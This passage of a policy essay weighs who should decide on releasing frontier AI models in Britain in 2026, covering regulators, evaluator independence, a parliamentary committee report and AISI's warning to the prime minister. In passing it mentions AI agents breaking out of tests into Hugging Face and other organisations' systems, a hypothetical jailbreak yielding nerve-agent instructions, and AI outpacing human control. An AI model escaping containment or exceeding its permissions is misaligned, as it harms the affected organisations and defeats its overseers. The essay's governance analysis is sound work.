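In 2016 the Panel said it could not judge the system's success until the government had fully put the system in place, so ministers could postpone a verdict by doing nothing. An auditor of AI testing should be free to report failure even if the government has never used its powers. The charter lets the Panel withdraw recognition from a regulator when the Panel has too little information to tell whether the regulator meets the criteria. With a similar rule for AI, a developer could not improve the verdict by withholding its records.

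### How eight decision-makers compare

The ratings below are rough judgements, drawn partly from these two cases and partly from the record of AISI, the CPSC and others.

| Candidate | Expertise | Independence | Accountability | Speed | Openness to challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministers | Low without advice | Low, because they want investment and good relations with other governments | High | High, if they already have the power | Medium |
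| Legislature | Low | Medium | High | Low | High, because it debates in public |
| Testing institute | High | Medium, because it needs access | Low | High | Low while its results stay secret |
| Separate regulator | Medium at first | High, if its funding is secure | Medium | Medium | High, if it must give reasons and hear appeals |
| Security agencies | High on cyberattacks and weapons | High from industry, low from ministers | Low in public | High | Low |
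| Courts | Low | High | Medium | Low, except for emergency orders | High |
| Independent evaluators | High | Depends on who selects and pays them | Low | High | Medium, if they publish their methods |
| Developers | High | None | Low | High | Low |

The legislature is well suited to set the acceptable level of risk, because the people who would bear the risk can vote its members out. Ministers, advised by testers, would have to propose a figure and explain it. Security agencies should contribute what they know about attackers, but they are a poor choice to set the level. The NSA's director decides which models Executive Order 14409 covers, and nobody outside the process can see the cutoff.

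A separate regulator is the best candidate to make decisions about an individual model. It would rely on the testing institute for evidence, and developers could appeal its decisions in court. Courts would be poor first decision-makers because judges must wait for someone to bring a case and then learn the technical background from the parties. They are still a valuable check on the regulator, as the window blinds case showed when judges rejected a rule that relied partly on unpublished evidence.

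Developers should keep the power to stop their own models because they can do so faster than anyone else. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without waiting for an order. But a developer's decision to release should not be final when a public tester has found a serious danger.

None of the eight is well placed to audit the system as a whole. The legislature comes closest, but it would need to delegate the work. It could appoint a small panel with the Press Recognition Panel's protections or use the public auditor that already checks government spending. Either could borrow technical staff who had not worked on the tests under review, for a few months at a time.

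### Who should have the power, and why

The Ada Lovelace Institute has made the fullest British proposal for a new authority. Its July 2026 report recommends a dedicated regulator that could compel developers to give access for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene when it identified harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The institute considers AISI's technical work world-class but sees a gap between identifying a risk and preventing it, because AISI depends on companies' cooperation and has no link to enforcement. The proposal addresses this gap, but its main weakness is how long a new regulator would take to set up. The regulator would have to recruit from the same small group of experts as AISI and the developers, and even Ofcom, an established regulator with staff, took more than a year to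 prepare its online safety rules.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls for an authority modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which decides whether aircraft are safe enough to fly in the United States. Models would have to pass technical tests and audits, and the government could block or reverse the release of those that failed. He argues that laws requiring companies to publish information were right while the risks were uncertain, but that frontier models now pose real dangers. He has also warned that AI could advance enormously in the years Congress might take to act (Turan, 2026).

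Amodei's company, Anthropic, has an interest in the outcome. It already spends heavily on testing, so compulsory tests would raise its costs less than a smaller rival's. A regulator with fixed procedures would also protect it from politically motivated treatment, and the government suspended its models two days after Amodei published the essay. But the regulator could also ban Anthropic's products, and Amodei's argument does not depend on who makes it. The comparison with aircraft is weaker because an aviation regulator can draw on decades of data from crashes and component tests, while a model's record may be a few weeks old.

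OpenAI published a different plan eight days before Anthropic published its own. Under OpenAI's plan, an evaluator would examine models but could not block their deployment, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains. This could give the public better information about the models, but the developer would still decide whether to deploy them.

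The Trump administration has maintained that existing powers are enough for now. Kessler told Congress that companies know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models if they do not follow the voluntary route. He expected the government to write more rules on releases, but did not accept that more regulation meant more national security. Existing powers are available immediately, and officials would be unwise to give them up before something better was ready. But these powers are designed to control what foreigners receive, so they would be poorly suited to a model that was most dangerous in the hands of an American. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected that private letters to individual companies were replacing rules that applied to everyone.

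Londono of the Cato Institute calls the companies' Joint Commitment "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation. The general case for self-regulation is good, since developers know their models best and can change a standard in weeks, and limiting the government's powers leaves it fewer to abuse. The June suspension strengthens the last point. Wheeler of the Brookings Institution takes the opposite view in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, stressing the need to make AI companies' decisions serve the public interest. OpenAI's delay in telling Australia about the Medicare breach supports his view.

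### What makes a paid evaluator independent

All these proposals depend on somebody testing the models honestly, and governments will probably pay private evaluators to do some of that work. An evaluator's independence depends on who selects and pays it, what it may publish and whom it must warn.

Letting developers choose their evaluators can bias the results even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five firms use equally defensible methods but differ in strictness, so that they find serious problems in 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the models they test. If a regulator assigned the firms at random, they would find problems in 30% of models on average. If every developer chose the most lenient firm, the figure would fall to 10%. The regulator should therefore assign evaluators from a list of qualified firms. A developer could object to a firm that worked for a competitor, but not to one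 with a reputation for strictness.

Under the press charter, a regulator that applies for recognition owes the Panel its fee whether or not it succeeds. This rule is worth copying for AI evaluators. It would remove the crudest pressure on them, but they would still hope for further work. An evaluator that earned £2 million from each of five tests a year for one developer would have £10 million a year at stake. If a damaging report raised the chance of losing that client by 50 percentage points, reporting honestly would cost the evaluator an expected £5 million a year. The regulator could avoid this by collecting a levy from all developers and paying evaluators from it. At £2 million each, twelve tests a year would cost £24 million, or £3 million for each of eight developers.

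Even an unpaid evaluator can lack independence. OpenAI, for example, set the limits of METR and Redwood's Hugging Face inquiry. The evaluator or the regulator should decide the scope of the work, including how much time and computing power the tests need.

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer's offices and systems, so they can watch a model during training and internal use, which an outside firm with three days' access cannot do. But they see the developer's staff every day, may hope for a job there, and cannot continue their work once the company switches off their accounts. Someone other than the developer should employ them, for a fixed term, with a ban on joining the developer for a year or two afterwards. The company should need the regulator's consent to remove an evaluator, and a copy of the evaluator's records should be kept where the company cannot alter it.

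An evaluator should be free to publish which version it tested, how long it had, what it concluded and whether it had too little access to conclude anything. The developer can fairly ask to withhold details that would help an attacker, and the regulator should decide any dispute. De Mooy sensibly suggests that secrecy in official reviews should cover specific technical findings, but not the fact that a review took place, its length or its outcome. The same limit would work for private reviews.

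A duty to warn has to override any confidentiality agreement. An evaluator who sees a serious danger should tell the person at the company who can stop the model and, at the same time, the regulator. If the model has entered someone else's system, the owner should hear about it that day. Other testers may also need a warning, because they could be running the same model under the same conditions. Some alarms will be false, so the law should protect evaluators who raise them in good faith.

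### When the institute, the developer and the minister disagree

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in ten days. The public testing institute reports that its experts built a jailbreak in 12 hours, and that the jailbroken model gave workable instructions for a nerve agent in 9 of 60 attempts. The developer replies that the instructions contain a chemical error that would defeat an amateur, and that its monitoring would catch the jailbreak anyway. The minister is about to announce the developer's new £2 billion data centre and wants the release to go ahead.

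| Design | Who prevails | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Developer | It may release the model after hearing the warning |
| Self-regulation with an outside auditor | Developer | Its board reads the report and decides |
| Evaluator that cannot block | Developer | It may release the model, though the public may learn of the dispute |
| Legislature decides each case | Developer | Ten days pass before a vote |
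| Minister can block | Minister | The release goes ahead |
| Security agency under a minister | Minister, in most cases | The agency can object in private |
| Judge can block if the government asks | Minister | The government never asks, so no judge sees the evidence |
| Testing institute can block | Institute | The release stops, even if the institute is wrong |
| Separate regulator can block | Regulator | It can hold the release while it checks the dispute |

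Having a judge decide is a weaker safeguard when a minister controls the application for a court order, because the minister can keep the case out of court. Anthropic's draft bill has this weakness, since only the Commerce Department could apply. Letting the testing institute or a regulator apply directly would fix it.

Letting the institute make the final decision would deal with the minister's conflict of interest. But the people who built the jailbreak would then be deciding whether their own finding was strong enough to stop a product, and the developer might be right about the chemistry.

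A regulator could have each question tested separately. An evaluator that neither side had chosen would repeat the test 40 times on the version intended for release. If the true success rate were still 15%, the chance that all 40 attempts would fail would be 0.85⁴⁰, or about 0.15%. Forty failures would therefore be strong evidence that the developer had blocked that attack or that the institute's result had depended on something unusual. Government chemists could check the alleged error in the instructions, and the institute could test whether the developer's monitoring detects the jailbreak.

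If the danger proved real, the regulator would compare it with the level of risk that the legislature had set as acceptable. The estimate of the danger would be uncertain, and the regulator might have to decide whether to delay the release because of that doubt. But neither the minister nor the developer could change the acceptable level that week to suit the data centre. The developer could appeal, and a court could check within days whether the regulator had followed the law and considered the evidence.

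A minister may sometimes have good reason to overrule the regulator, for instance if hospitals under cyberattack urgently needed the model to find flaws in their own systems. The law could allow this if the minister signed a written direction stating the risk and the reason for accepting it, and sent it to the legislature within a few days, in private if necessary. The minister's decision would stand, but the minister would be personally accountable for it, which might deter one whose main reason was the data centre.

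The same procedure should apply when a minister wants to stop a model that the testers consider acceptable. If it had existed in June 2026, Lutnick would have had to persuade a regulator that Fable 5 was too dangerous, or sign a direction to suspend it against the regulator's advice. He could still have acted the same evening with a short interim order, and Anthropic would have known what it had to disprove.

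## Applying the tests to Britain in December 2026

Britain had none of these arrangements in the autumn of 2026, when it faced the question that Narayan had raised in August. From September through November, two parliamentary committees called for legislation, AISI warned the prime minister that AI might advance beyond human control, and he announced a cabinet committee on AI. He did not say then whether voluntary testing still protected the public well enough. There is already enough evidence to judge parts of the system, but the facts needed to judge the rest are unpublished.

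### From Narayan's statement to the November report

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised more than Narayan offered. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, quotes its commitment to "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The promise did not depend on voluntary testing failing first. The Guardian reported that plans for compulsory testing had lapsed under Keir Starmer, whom Andy Burnham replaced as prime minister in July 2026.

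On 4 September a Commons committee asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, or whether he was considering new legal requirements. That month Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham in the Commons about a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Burnham acknowledged that AI posed "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

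Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill on 14 September. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), mostly concerns discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress. The committee also said, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, that regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block those with unacceptable risks. It wanted a new statutory body with the power to do both. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* adds that the committee's proposed prohibitions extended to developing very powerful systems such as artificial superintelligence, with the details left to a public consultation.

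Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, object that one regulator for every sector might lack specialist knowledge and that an Act would take time. The first objection is much weaker against a law that covers only frontier models. The government had until 14 November to reply, but according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the deadline passed with no commitments.

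On 8 October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Narayan's measures that month included amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and the government also promised AISI an extra £120 million.

MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened a new inquiry on 13 October. They heard first from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then from representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and last from AISI and senior officials (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The committee published its report five weeks later.

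### What the November report recommended

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called AISI's work invaluable and wanted it protected. But it said that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when a company and the public testers disagree about whether a model is safe. Labour MPs hold seven of the committee's eleven seats, so this criticism did not come mainly from the government's opponents.

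That follows from the word "voluntary" and would be true even if every developer had always cooperated. It is a good reason to want a legal power in reserve, but weaker evidence that the present system has failed. The committee's ten gaps are more specific:

1. Britain has not defined which harms are unacceptable or set risk thresholds.
2. No law gives the authorities access to models.
3. Nobody has to verify developers' safety claims independently.
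4. Controls on training, testing, containment and internal use are insufficient.
5. Developers need not produce independently scrutinised safety evidence before deploying a high-risk system.
6. Developers need not report incidents and near misses.
7. No authority can restrict or halt unsafe development or deployment.
8. Safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can reverse, such as models that anyone can download.
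9. People who suffer harm have inadequate routes to redress, and liability is unclear.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

Some of these gaps have little to do with voluntary testing. Liability, for example, would still need attention even if AISI had full access to every model. The fourth and sixth gaps matter more here because they bear directly on the summer's breaches.

The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. It would create a regulator separate from AISI, and developers of designated high-risk systems would have to substantiate their safety claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access. A material change in a model's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. The Society for Computers & Law lists what the regulator could do about a dangerous model:

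- pause high-risk training and testing;
- delay or prohibit deployment;
- suspend a service whose risks the developer cannot control.

Some of these powers would reach further than others. The committee itself notes that most leading developers are American or Chinese and outside Britain's jurisdiction. A regulator could stop OpenAI from selling a model in Britain, but it would struggle to pause a training run in Texas.

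Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide which risks society should accept. AISI would supply the technical evidence and the regulator would enforce the limits. The committee also wants companies, MPs and the public to know who chose each limit, what evidence supports it and how to challenge it. This is a clear improvement on leaving the decision to developers. But ministers also court investment from AI companies, so they should have to put the level of risk they propose to accept to a vote in Parliament. The plan also leaves open who would audit the whole system, since ministers, AISI and the regulator would each be judging their own work.

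The timetable is another weakness. If the government introduced the bill in July 2027 and developers had to comply a year later, the requirements would take effect 20 months after the report. In that time, the length of tasks that models can manage would grow 32-fold if it doubled every four months, and almost sixfold if it doubled every eight. Even if the committee is right about the bill, a faster measure may be needed until developers have to comply.

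### AISI's letter and Burnham's evidence

Burnham gave his clearest public response to these pressures on 30 November, in evidence to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of Commons committees. He relied on a four-page letter that the AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) had written to him the day before. His office published the letter on the afternoon of the hearing. AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and AISI wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human involvement, "has come a lot closer in recent months".

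AISI was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It also told Burnham that current safety techniques have significant limitations, with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems" (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). AISI added that self-improvement might begin before any signs of it appeared, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which relays a Politico report.

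If that is right, a government that waits for an incident before legislating could act too late. But AISI was mainly warning about future models and the methods for controlling them. Safety techniques could be inadequate even if every developer cooperated fully, so the warning does not by itself show that voluntary access has failed.

Burnham set out four principles for an international agreement, which he hopes to reach when Britain hosts the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027:

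- Humans should be able to control AI, notice when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks.
- AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

He accepted that the world could not wait until the summit to act. He announced a cabinet committee, which he will chair, to pursue the opportunities of AI while managing it safely. That makes one group of ministers responsible for both promoting AI and judging its risks. The Budget had also provided £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

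On testing, the prime minister asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, which they can decline. In its statement, his office proposed no legal duty to submit a model, no power to delay a release and no frontier AI bill. It did promise to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which will require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government will amend the bill to commit to reviewing whether it should cover government services. None of this was a reply to the November report, which was less than two weeks old.

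### Risk level, participation and incidents

The British government has not stated what level of risk from frontier AI it would accept, so nobody can say whether the remaining risk is above its limit. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), reports that the government has interpreted AI safety as preventing and mitigating harms. Neither that definition nor Burnham's four principles give a probability or size of harm that ministers would tolerate.

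Figures on participation are almost as scarce. Coverage fell below 100% in September, when AISI did not have Mythos 5.1, and stability fell below 100% in February, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The public record contains no reliable percentage for any of the six measures, and no information on the share of serious findings that developers left unfixed.

On the day of Burnham's appearance, Amodei said Anthropic was delaying the next stage in developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety (WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*). This is evidence in the companies' favour because it shows that a leading developer will sometimes slow down without a legal order. But it would count towards the action rate only if an outside tester's finding had led to the delay.

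The summer's incidents point more to a gap in coverage than to poor testing. Agreements to test models before release did not cover containment during developers' own experiments or give ministers a right to a prompt report.

In late November, attackers forced the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state benefits, to take services offline. Burnham told MPs that the speed and nature of the attack indicated the use of AI tools. What this means for voluntary testing depends on which model the attackers used:

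- If they got past the safeguards of a model that AISI had tested, investigators would need to know whether AISI had warned about the weakness and whether the developer had fixed it.
- If they used a model that its developer had kept from AISI, the attack would be evidence that participation was too low.
- If they used an older or downloadable model, a duty to test new models before release would probably not have helped.

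Investigators had not established who was responsible. Until they establish that and identify the model, the attack is a good reason to improve the department's defences but provides little evidence about testing.

Burnham also said that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Some of the rise could come from organisations getting better at recognising such attacks or becoming more willing to report them. Burnham gave no breakdown of the causes.

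### The verdicts

Meeting one of the 2024 British conditions strengthens the case for legislating, while meeting the American or market-share test favours the voluntary system.

| Test | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable-risk level stated | Not met | Ministers have published no limit |
| Britain 2024: existing measures are no longer adequate | Met | They did not contain agents during tests or ensure prompt reports |
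| Britain 2024: ministers cannot be confident in all relevant parties | Met | AISI lacked a leading model, and its claimed access leaves out Chinese developers |
| Britain 2024: existing powers cannot deal with the risks | Met for testing and blocking releases | No regulator can do either |
| Britain 2024: targeted measures would reduce the risks | Met | Access and reporting duties would address known failures |
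| Britain 2024: they would reduce risks significantly without unduly dampening innovation | Unknown | Nobody knows how developers would respond |
| American test: the voluntary standard adequately reduces the risk | Not met | Britain has no finally approved standard to rely on |
| American test: substantial compliance is likely | Unknown | The number of untested releases is unpublished |
| Market share: participants account for at least 80% | Unknown | No figures show how much British use is covered |

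Ministers could dispute the first of the 2024 verdicts because, without a stated risk level, they have no threshold for judging measures inadequate. That objection would be fair against a claim about the total risk of mass deaths, but it does not excuse a system in which agents entered real organisations' computers and ministers depended on the developers to tell them.

The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, told the Joint Committee that AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", as Mondaq reports. Existing law may cope well with some harms after release, but it doesn't let anyone examine an unwilling developer's model before release.

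AISI plans to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. These would be useful, but under the American test the American agency cannot rely on a draft, and a British minister should not rely on one either. Britain might well pass the market-share test if British users mostly choose tested American models. As in the earlier example of the eight imaginary developers, a pass would be little evidence of protection against a dangerous model with few users.

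The voluntary system therefore fails the American test, which requires both parts. It meets the British conditions for inadequacy, but the remaining British conditions are undecided because ministers must also find that a law would do enough good without unacceptable drawbacks. The evidence is strongest on internal testing and incident reporting, where ministers can already conclude that voluntary arrangements are inadequate. They cannot yet conclude the same about tests of models from developers that cooperate fully, because that part of the system may be working well if those developers fixed nearly everything AISI found.

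### The documents that would settle the rest

AISI's records would be the most useful evidence. Coverage, access and the action rate could all be measured from a list of every frontier release since January 2025, with the version AISI received, the days of access, the serious findings and the retest results.

Several other documents would settle narrower questions:

- The correspondence about Mythos 5.1 between AISI, Anthropic and the White House would show who withheld it, and so whether a British law could have helped.
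- The access agreements would show whether developers can withdraw without notice or stop AISI from publishing a finding.
- The DWP investigation could identify the model and show whether AISI had tested it.
- Figures on British use of each developer's models would settle the market-share test, though downloaded copies would be hard to count.
- An impact assessment for a narrow testing law would estimate what it would cost and whether developers would leave the British market.

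Narayan's reply to the letter of 4 September should show whether ministers still considered voluntary commitments sufficient, and the replies to the two committees should show whether they did at later dates. Each reply should include the figures that ministers used, because a minister's statement of confidence is no substitute for the records behind it.

### The government's defence and the committee's reply

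The government's best defence is that a British law would not fix what went wrong. AISI gained access to most leading Western models without compulsion and found flaws before release. The clearest threat to that access came from Washington, and diplomacy, not legislation, ended the threat within weeks. Attackers can also use downloadable models that no British testing law could recall, so the government is spending on cyber defences and pursuing a G20 agreement.

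Ministers could also use AISI's letter to argue that Britain should develop the standards first and legislate afterwards. If nobody has reliable evidence that safety techniques will work on more capable models, a law might demand proof of safety that no developer can produce. Narayan said in April that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated where people use them, and that AISI's role was to build the evidence for government decisions.

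The committee's best reply is that the government's defence is based on a period when most developers wanted to cooperate. The law is for cases where a developer refuses access, hides an incident or releases a model against AISI's advice. More money would help AISI test the models it already has, but would not give it access to a model that a company withheld. The possibility that the available safety techniques don't work is also a reason to let someone other than the developer delay a release while testers learn more.

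The committee also said that the search for international agreement must not delay safeguards at home. It wants ministers to publish their G20 objectives within three months, but a summit in November 2027 cannot replace a domestic deadline. Burnham's warning that the world cannot wait makes it harder for him to argue that it can. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the journalist Tom Ough as saying that it took the DWP attack and AISI's letter to get the prime minister "truly exercised" about AI.

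The committee has the better argument on access, incident reporting and a temporary power to hold a release in Britain. Each measure addresses a specific weakness, and none requires a developer to prove that a model is perfectly safe. The government has the stronger argument on pausing training abroad, because British law could rarely enforce a pause there. That objection supports passing a narrower bill than the committee proposed, rather than no bill.
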